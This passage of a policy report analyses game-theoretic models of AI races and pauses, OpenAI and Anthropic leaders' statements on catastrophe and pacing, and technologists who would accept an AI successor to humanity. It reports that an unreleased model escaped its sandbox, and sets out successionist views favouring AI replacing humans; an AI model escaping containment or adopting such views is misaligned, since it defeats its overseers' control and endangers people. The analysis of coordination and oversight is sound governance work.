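Tan's benchmark for the race is a planner who cares about both players and so counts D twice. With the numbers used above, this planner would wait until V reached 62.5. The planner ignores everyone outside the race, so a planner who cared about all of humanity would wait even longer.

Tan proposes, among other remedies, making the leader liable for a private penalty. The follower doesn't share this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. In his formula, the leader pays only if its system fails, and a penalty of 2D, or 200 here, raises the threshold to 62.5. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but he thinks smaller penalties would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

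The penalty he describes is stricter than the one in his formula. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying, and would forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This penalty can be much smaller, because a developer who deploys without a certificate is certain to lose the money. In the example, a penalty of 40 is enough to raise the threshold to 62.5. The penalty also doesn't depend on anyone surviving an extinction to collect it.

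Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied. If the follower gets 40% of the value, being first matters much less, and the threshold again rises to 62.5. With equal shares, no player in his basic model would want to deploy first, whatever the value of V.

The two remedies have different effects once an owner preference is added. In the table, the penalty follows Tan's formula and applies only after a failure, and the cost of the rival's catastrophe stays at 100.

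| Cost of own catastrophe | Threshold with no remedy | With a penalty of 200 | With 40% for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The penalty raises every threshold by 50, and a regulator could close the remaining gap by adding the difference between Dr and Do to the penalty, but it would first have to find out how large that difference is. Sharing the prize multiplies the threshold by five, which has no effect if the threshold is already 0. A player that loses only 40 from its own catastrophe wants to deploy first even when the rival gets half the prize.

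The penalty calculation also assumes that money keeps its value for whoever loses it. Tan concedes that a leader might gladly forfeit its deposit for dominance. A builder who expects AGI to make money meaningless, or who cares mainly about creating a successor, would have even less reason to worry about the deposit.

Both remedies are also hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues propose that a windfall clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep everything. In their model, firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, because a disaster is equally bad for all of them. A firm that minded its own disaster less would presumably gain less from signing. States are even harder to bind than firms, because no regulator can demand a deposit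 from the United States or China.

Stopping the rival from deploying would deter a player with an owner preference without changing what it wants or taking its money. In the table of thresholds for different values of r, the player who minds its own catastrophe half as much as the rival's has a threshold of 0 if the rival is certain to deploy and 25 if the rival is certain not to.

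## Whether a pause holds when one state fears catastrophe less

In Tan's model, a player has good reason to wait only if its rival will probably wait too. Two states could try to assure each other of this by agreeing to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when such a pause would be in each state's own interest. Their answer depends mainly on how bad each state thinks it would be to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at most cognitive work.

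### Two thresholds for pausing

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its safety level is 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. As in the Oxford model, only the winner's safety matters.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1) and C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, a state that is ahead by Δ in capability wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability.

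Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ works like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses then has a 68% chance of winning, and each state's expected payoffs are as follows.

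| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.321 − 0.102C |
| Race | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Pausing is better once C reaches about 0.76 if the rival pauses, or about 2.16 if the rival races. A state whose C lies between these thresholds does whatever it expects its rival to do.

C matters even against a racing rival because a state that pauses still has a 32% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Pausing therefore reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger.

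In general, let s be the safety level of a racing state, let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let p be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The conditions for pausing are

$$\text{if the rival pauses: } C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,p-1,$$

$$\text{if the rival races: } C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,p-1.$$

A state that is behind has a higher p, so it needs a higher C before it will pause. With a gap of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the two states have very different thresholds.

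| | Joins a pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader | 0 | 0.70 |
| Follower | 1.57 | 3.63 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1 for both states, the result is Subversion, and the risk of catastrophe is about 7%.

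Both thresholds can also be written in terms of a state's critical risk, which is W/(1 + C) with these payoffs. An equal rival joins a pause if its critical risk is below 57%, and pauses alone if it is below 32%. A state with a W of 0.5 and a C of 1 therefore behaves the same as one with a W of 1 and a C of 3, since both have a critical risk of 25%.

*The Selfish Moratorium* is an essay in which Roussel and colleagues explain their argument for a wider audience. One reader objects that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models and using AI in industry. If so, China's W is low, and China might keep to a pause even if it feared catastrophe no more than the United States did.

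### Giving each state its own cost of catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave unequal beliefs about it to future work. This report extends their model below by letting C differ between the states. We assume that the states are equally capable, that each knows the other's C, and that W is 1 and σ is 0.2.

| C for each state | What the states do | Risk of catastrophe |
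|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 3 and 1 | Both pause | 0% |
| 3 and 0.5 | Only the bolder state races | 10% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | Both race | 15% |

When C is 1 for both states, they are in a game of trust, and each pauses only if it is at least 70% sure that the other will.

If C rises to 3 for one state, that state pauses whatever its rival does. The rival's C is still 1, but it knows the other state will pause, so it prefers to pause too. The joint pause is then the only equilibrium, so inequality helps here.

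If the bolder state's C is only 0.5, it races even though its rival pauses. It wins 68% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 10%. If the fearful state raced too, the risk would be 15%. Pausing makes the world safer, but it cuts the fearful state's chance of winning from 50% to 32%.

The final pair has the same average C as the first, but the two states' unequal fear makes a race certain, whereas the first pair could have paused. The less fearful state always races, and the other isn't fearful enough to pause alone.

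Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. The two pairs that include a C of 0.5 show how this can happen, although in one of them the fearful state still reduces the risk by a third. The curse doesn't apply when the two states have C values of 3 and 1, because the less cautious state doesn't want to race alone.

A small inducement could change the outcome when C is 3 for the fearful state and 0.5 for the bolder one. The bolder state gets 0.526 from racing alone and 0.5 from a joint pause, so a benefit worth 3% of the value of winning would keep it in the pause if it would lose that benefit by racing. The fearful state has much more to gain, since a joint pause would raise its payoff from about 0.02 to 0.5.

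Convincing the bolder state that racing is more dangerous would work too. If both states thought that racing at the same speed carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, either would pause alone once its C reached 0.30. Roussel and colleagues base their claim that C is rising on expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes, but much of that evidence concerns how likely a catastrophe is, while C measures how bad it would be. A rise in either could make a pause more attractive, though *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still see more benefit than cost in racing.

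States also have a reason to exaggerate their fear of catastrophe in this game of trust, because a rival that believes them is more likely to pause, whereas in Chicken a leader gains by seeming not to fear a crash. A state that secretly plans to race would also claim to fear catastrophe greatly.

### When one state's fear is not enough

The stable pause with C at 3 and 1 depends on several features of the model, including how much luck affects the race. If σ is 0.1, a small advantage in speed counts for more, and the thresholds for equal rivals rise to 1.59 and 8.86. The bolder state then races whatever its rival does, the fearful state races in response, and the risk is 15%.

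Which state is ahead also matters. With σ back at 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, both states pause if the leader has a C of 1 and the follower a C of 2. If those C values are swapped, the follower races. As in the extended Oxford model, the attitude of whoever is behind matters most.

More seriously, a state that "pauses" in this model can still win. Calls to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe motivate the paper, but its formulas describe two states that keep working toward it with full precautions. Suppose instead that pausing means giving up the race, and that a joint pause is still worth 0.5 to each state. Against a racing rival, pausing is then worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. C cancels, as it does in Tan's model, so no state pauses alone, however much it fears catastrophe. A state joins a pause only if its C is at least 2.33. If one state's C is 3 and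 the other's is 1, the second won't join, so both race.

A mild owner preference is also enough to undo the stable pause. Suppose the fearful state values a catastrophe caused by its rival at −3 and one caused by its own system at −2.4. It would now race if its rival did, because racing replaces some of the rival's catastrophes with its own. It still prefers a joint pause, but the two states are again in a game of trust.

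### RAND's condition for cooperation

One state's fear has even less influence in a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the risk of catastrophe, whichever finishes first.

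Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore worthwhile if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both countries may keep to the baseline or both may accelerate. If the rival accelerates, a country suffers c whatever it does, so it accelerates too.

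Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same payoffs and perceptions, and they list this assumption among the model's limitations. This report extends the model again by giving each country its own c. Let A − B be 1 and x be 0.32, so that a country gains 0.18 by accelerating alone. If c is 0.45 for one country and 0.15 for the other, the less fearful country accelerates and the other follows. These values of c correspond to a 15% risk of catastrophe with C at 3 and 1, the same values of C that produced a stable pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.

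The two models disagree because only Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner prevents the catastrophe. Their assumption suits a superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. RAND's assumption suits dangers that a country creates just by accelerating, such as war between great powers or new weapons in the wrong hands. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, and a very fearful country might then hold back alone.

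In RAND's model, an AI race can also be very different from the nuclear standoffs described earlier. The race becomes a game of Chicken only if c is negative, which would make the risk of catastrophe a benefit. In Chicken, a driver who swerves avoids the crash, but in the model a country that gives way to an accelerating rival faces the same risk as before.

In a second version, the countries invest over many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns from AI. Call the return from mutual caution G and the return from accelerating alone F. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

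$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big] < G-F.$$

These returns can keep a country cautious even if it doesn't fear catastrophe. With the same numbers, a country that doesn't mind catastrophe at all has a c of 0. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, this country will stay cautious as long as it earns at least 0.02 more per round from caution than from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 0.18 more. Ordinary benefits could therefore restrain such a country while AGI is far away, but probably not once it is close.

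Incentives other than fear of catastrophe help a pause hold only if caution is more beneficial than racing in the meantime. Fortune (2026) carried an argument that AI competition is a stag hunt, in which countries could gain more by cooperating on policy, governance and trade than by racing. This argument would appeal even to a country that didn't fear catastrophe. However, a country could share in trade and still accelerate in secret, so Abraham and colleagues think cooperation would require ways to verify what each side is doing.

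### How quickly would anyone notice cheating?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can verify or enforce rules about how states use them. To see whether states would keep such an agreement, they give the agreement a value of 1 and winning a race a value of U. Both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a state cheats, its rival finds out and a race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the cheater wins with probability w. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

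$$U(1-d)\,w < 1.$$

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state would cheat only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the state's chance of winning much closer to 50%.

They concede that treating defeat as being as bad as catastrophe is probably unrealistic, and expect that correcting this would make cheating somewhat more tempting. The table, calculated for this report, shows how much more tempting, and adds states that mind catastrophe less.

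| Value of defeat | Value of catastrophe | Chance of winning at which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 61% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

A state that hates defeat is less likely to cheat on a pause, because cheating would start a race that it might lose. In a standoff, where holding back means conceding, hating defeat has the opposite effect. But such a state would also be quicker to abandon the pause if it suspected its rival of cheating.

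When the risk of catastrophe is 10%, fearing it less only slightly increases a state's incentive to cheat. Even a state that considers catastrophe no worse than the agreement wouldn't cheat with a 60% chance of winning, as long as it still dreaded defeat. Fast detection could therefore restrain a state that doesn't fear catastrophe. It would be much less effective against a state that could also tolerate defeat, because that state would cheat with a slightly better than even chance of winning.

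A state's fear of catastrophe matters more when the risk is higher. When d is one third, a state that values catastrophe at 0 would never cheat, but one that values it at 0.5 would cheat if its chance of winning were above 83%. This affects which kind of agreement to choose. If the chips only verify compliance, states keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and a breakdown could start a sudden and very dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might stabilize the agreement, but it could deter only a state that minds catastrophe.

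They also consider a leading state that sees little reason to join, and suggest that its rival could offer it concessions. Concessions would also suit the bolder state in Roussel and colleagues' model, which needed only a small inducement to pause.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and the commentator Hunter Ash both think an agreement to hold back would fail. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which found that the race is a stag hunt above a certain risk of doom, quotes them at length. Aschenbrenner argues that governments worried enough to take safety seriously would also see how much they could lose by falling months behind, so the temptation to break the agreement would be too strong. Ash objects that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the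 same act. If a rival secretly builds an aligned AGI, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

The 50% threshold is correct in the essay's model only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it is lower if doom is worse. In a joint pause, each side holds back because its own AI might kill everyone, not because it fears retaliation, which is why unequal fear matters so much here. A nuclear power that stopped worrying about accidents would still fear its enemy's missiles, but a state that stopped minding doom would lose its main reason not to build while its rival paused.

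According to the essay, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. That's right, because a player deciding whether to break a joint pause compares building with a world in which nobody builds. But the players have to trust each other much more if losing is worse. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a player will pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, the player has to be at least 71% sure. So even if Aschenbrenner and Ash are wrong about which game it is, they could still be right that a pause would be hard to keep.

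As a player's fear of catastrophe falls, it also has to be more confident that its rival will pause before it is willing to pause itself. If that fear falls far enough, it builds whatever its rival does. With losing again valued at −1, a player that values catastrophe at −5 has to be 80% sure that its rival will pause, while one that values it at −3 builds regardless. A more fearful state may struggle to tell which of these players it faces, and could give up on a pause that the −5 player would have kept.

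Others reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive, a race would greatly increase the risks of war and loss of control. Their argument is strongest for governments that put survival first, which a state that fears catastrophe less may not do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risks could make cooperation possible.

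Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that RAND's countries choose before a race has begun, while Tan's players already assume their rival will go ahead. This makes the two conclusions compatible, since RAND's countries also accelerate if they expect their rival to. A stag hunt can turn into a race without anyone's preferences changing, because the players stop expecting each other to wait.

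One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The reader pointed out that for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think this way, but allowed that the heads of AI companies might.

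## What OpenAI's founders and leaders said they feared, 2015 to 2026

The people running OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have left an unusually full record of how they rank the possible outcomes of an AI race. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its mission, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public.

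### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. He told a jury in Oakland in April 2026 that Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favors their own species (Fortune, 2026). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

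Other accounts of Page's views are less stark. A reader's comment under Habryka's *OpenAI email archives* (2024), an online compilation of the founders' emails, quotes a New York Times article on the quarrel. According to the article, Page expected that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page thought digital minds would almost certainly turn out well if people left them free.

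In Musk's version, Page knows that humanity might die out and doesn't much mind. In Tegmark's version, Page expects a good future, so he and Musk disagree at least partly about what AI would do. All of these accounts are weak evidence of how Page ranks the outcomes, because they rely on other people's memories of a conversation and Musk has competed with Google for years.

Even Musk doesn't say that Page cared who owned the AI. Someone content with any surviving AI has no special reason to build it first, whereas the builders Harris described want the successor to be their own.

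The story also explains less about OpenAI's origins than Musk suggests. The Times places the argument at his birthday party in the summer of 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, so if the Times is right, the proposal came before the insult.

### The founding emails

In that first email, Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. He didn't say whether he feared that Google would lose control of its AI, which would make him a would-be saviour, or that it would keep control and misuse it, which would be enmity.

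Later emails are more specific. Those in the table come from Habryka's compilation and from OpenAI (2024), a selection the company published while Musk was suing it.

| Date | Writer | Statement | What it mainly expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Brockman | The aim should be "humanity winning", not one company | Low enmity |
| February 2016 | Musk | A win by DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news" | Enmity |
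| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control" of AGI | Enmity toward a colleague |
| January 2018 | Musk | Everyone except Google faces "irrelevance" | Enmity |
| January 2018 | Brockman | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | High cost of catastrophe |
| January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI alone is on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years | Belief in being the safer developer |

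Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is enmity in the strict sense, because he feared what would happen if the rival's AI worked. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. He responded to their letter by ending the discussions.

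In the same letter, people who had worked closely with Altman for almost two years told him they didn't understand his "cost function", and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Outsiders who try to infer an executive's preferences from speeches and blog posts have much less to go on.

The founders' enmity would be easier to defend if an AGI dictatorship could never be overthrown, for the reason Hook gave about worldwide Communist rule. But Brockman took Russell's side in January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, and that it was unwilling to destroy the world in a very close race. Read literally, this treats a rival's victory as better than catastrophe, so it implies a critical risk below 100%. Like the answers to the Cold War polls, it doesn't show how far below.

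Brockman was also thinking about OpenAI's reputation, since he made this point in a list of ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool". In the same email he proposed custom AI chips, a massive data center and growing the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He could sincerely fear catastrophe and still want to expand fast, because he believed OpenAI was closest to solving safety.

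Musk's testimony shows a similar mixture. He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, though its verdict doesn't establish what either side feared. Musk said he would appeal.

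### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter addresses the danger of a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This is a promise of low enmity toward a careful rival. In the Oxford model, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution if the follower's enmity is 0.2 or less. OpenAI could therefore have made another company's AI safer by promising to give way, if that company believed the promise.

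The wording gives a rival little reason to rely on the promise. OpenAI decides who counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company convinced that it is the safest developer will rarely find that anyone else qualifies. The stated trigger is only an example. The promise also becomes harder to keep when AGI is near and the potential gains look largest. OpenAI nonetheless later cited the clause as evidence of good incentives in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), listing it with the cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to discourage racing.

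The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to Reuters, the board then approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. But the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman to be candid, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

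By September 2026 the clause was harder to ignore. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as "currently winning" the AI race. It is debatable whether Anthropic then had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and whether OpenAI would have accepted it as value-aligned. The Charter gives nobody outside OpenAI the power to decide either question, and OpenAI went on competing.

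OpenAI had also adopted new principles by then. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April, left out the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported at the time. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That resembles a joint pause, after which OpenAI could resume the race, whereas in the Charter it had promised to concede. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but didn't mention the missing clause.

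OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, so the company seems to have replaced the promise in practice without formally withdrawing it. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company.

### The proposal for limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

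OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

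Altman and Brockman also wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is the second of Harris's three scenarios, which he thought a company head might find acceptable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather not build superintelligence at all.

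Their statement doesn't cover what they would do if a rival were about to build the technology. A player in Tan's "suicide region" could sincerely say it would rather nobody built it, and still deploy first. Altman and Brockman therefore express how bad they think catastrophe would be, but they don't promise to concede. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, which suggests that falling behind worries them too.

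For the measure of capability, they backed perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word of a text, p₂ to the second and so on up to the Nth, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's next-word predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a pick among eight equally likely words. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would be a score that labs agreed not to go below until they had the required safeguards.

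Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, labs can easily game it, and the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the first stage, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful in the second.

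### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact not to build better models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

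*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Such a request gives grounds for suspicion whichever company makes it, because a leader could use a shared limit to protect its position and a laggard could use one to slow the leader down. Support for a joint limit is therefore weak evidence that a company fears catastrophe, and unilateral restraint is stronger evidence.

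Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, is for labs to adopt common limits individually, which might avoid some of the legal risk. But separate announcements give each lab less assurance that the others will hold back, and a lab in a stag hunt needs that assurance. A law that binds every company would solve both problems. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would include independent testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

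### What a convincing commitment would look like

OpenAI has also acted to its own disadvantage. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's November proposal dated a pause in training and testing to September and said it had come "at a real competitive cost".

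The pause is some evidence against an owner preference, because a builder who took comfort in being replaced by its own system would have had less reason to stop. But a company might also pause to reassure its staff, customers or regulators. In September, Altman said that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

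Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made a different kind of sacrifice by publishing OpenAI's internal scores, which he admitted would show competitors where the company stood. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. The disclosure is irreversible but doesn't restrict what OpenAI does next.

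A convincing commitment would be a small burden to a company that meant to keep it and a large one to a company that didn't. Outsiders would also need to be able to tell when a company had broken it. Suppose that secretly passing a limit is worth 30 to a company, whether or not anyone finds out, and that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it. If the company forfeits a deposit of 40 when caught, it loses 32 on average by cheating, which is more than the 30 it gains. If the inspectors have only a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit has to be more than 60.

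The November proposal lacks most of these features. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Amodei's plan goes further on checking. Anthropic committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and by November it had begun working with them. They can examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products, which would make a breach harder to hide. But a company that can dismiss its evaluators could do so just when the stakes were highest.

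OpenAI could have made its Charter clause more convincing in the same way, by letting an outside panel decide when a rival qualified and signing a contract in advance to lend that rival computing power. In November 2015 Altman planned a similar internal check. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. But a company's own board is a weak check if staff and investors can force it out, as they did after it dismissed Altman in 2023.

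### Developers who stay outside

Even a pact that every member kept would not bind developers who never joined. In the Oxford model, if capabilities are public and luck plays no part, two equally capable companies cut their safety to zero to beat each other. A pact between them removes that pressure, but they still have to stay ahead of any outsider. If the outsider is 0.4 behind them in capability and its enmity is 0.5, the members can keep a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. The risk rises to 60% if the outsider's enmity is 1, and to 80% if its enmity is 0.5 but it is only 0.1 behind.

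Members can therefore be more cautious if they widen their lead over outsiders or persuade the outsiders to join. Amodei wants to do both. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an understanding with China, with export controls kept in place. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

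Amodei is also unusually open about the limits of his restraint. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason reflects enmity, although he also expects Anthropic's example to make the whole industry safer. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment, just as OpenAI kept the right to decide when a rival deserved its help.

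## People who would accept an AI successor to humanity

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future. Some well-known technologists, called successionists, disagree in print. They think it would be acceptable or good for a suitable AI to replace humanity. They differ over what makes a successor suitable, which affects how each of them would behave in a race.

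### What has to survive

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early successionist who described his vision in unusual detail. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He insisted that this would not be oblivion, because intelligent machines would carry on human culture without the genes that had produced it. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) also described a way for individuals to join in. A robot surgeon would scan a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replace each layer with a computer simulation, which the patient could test before the surgeon removed the tissue. Moravec thought the knowledge that life has accumulated must survive, in whatever body, including what dolphins, elephants and even the simplest organisms had learned or stored in their genes.

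Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, thought machines could succeed humanity without killing anyone. He imagined people living in comfortable retirement on Earth around 2050. Voters would tax fully automated companies to pay everyone a pension, and would require that obedience to the law be built into the companies' characters. Anyone who wanted to grow into a superintelligence would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. But Moravec expected the beings in space to eat neighbors that failed to keep up, and thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before joining them.

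Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: nobody runs the world as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks the successors could be AI or humans enhanced by it.

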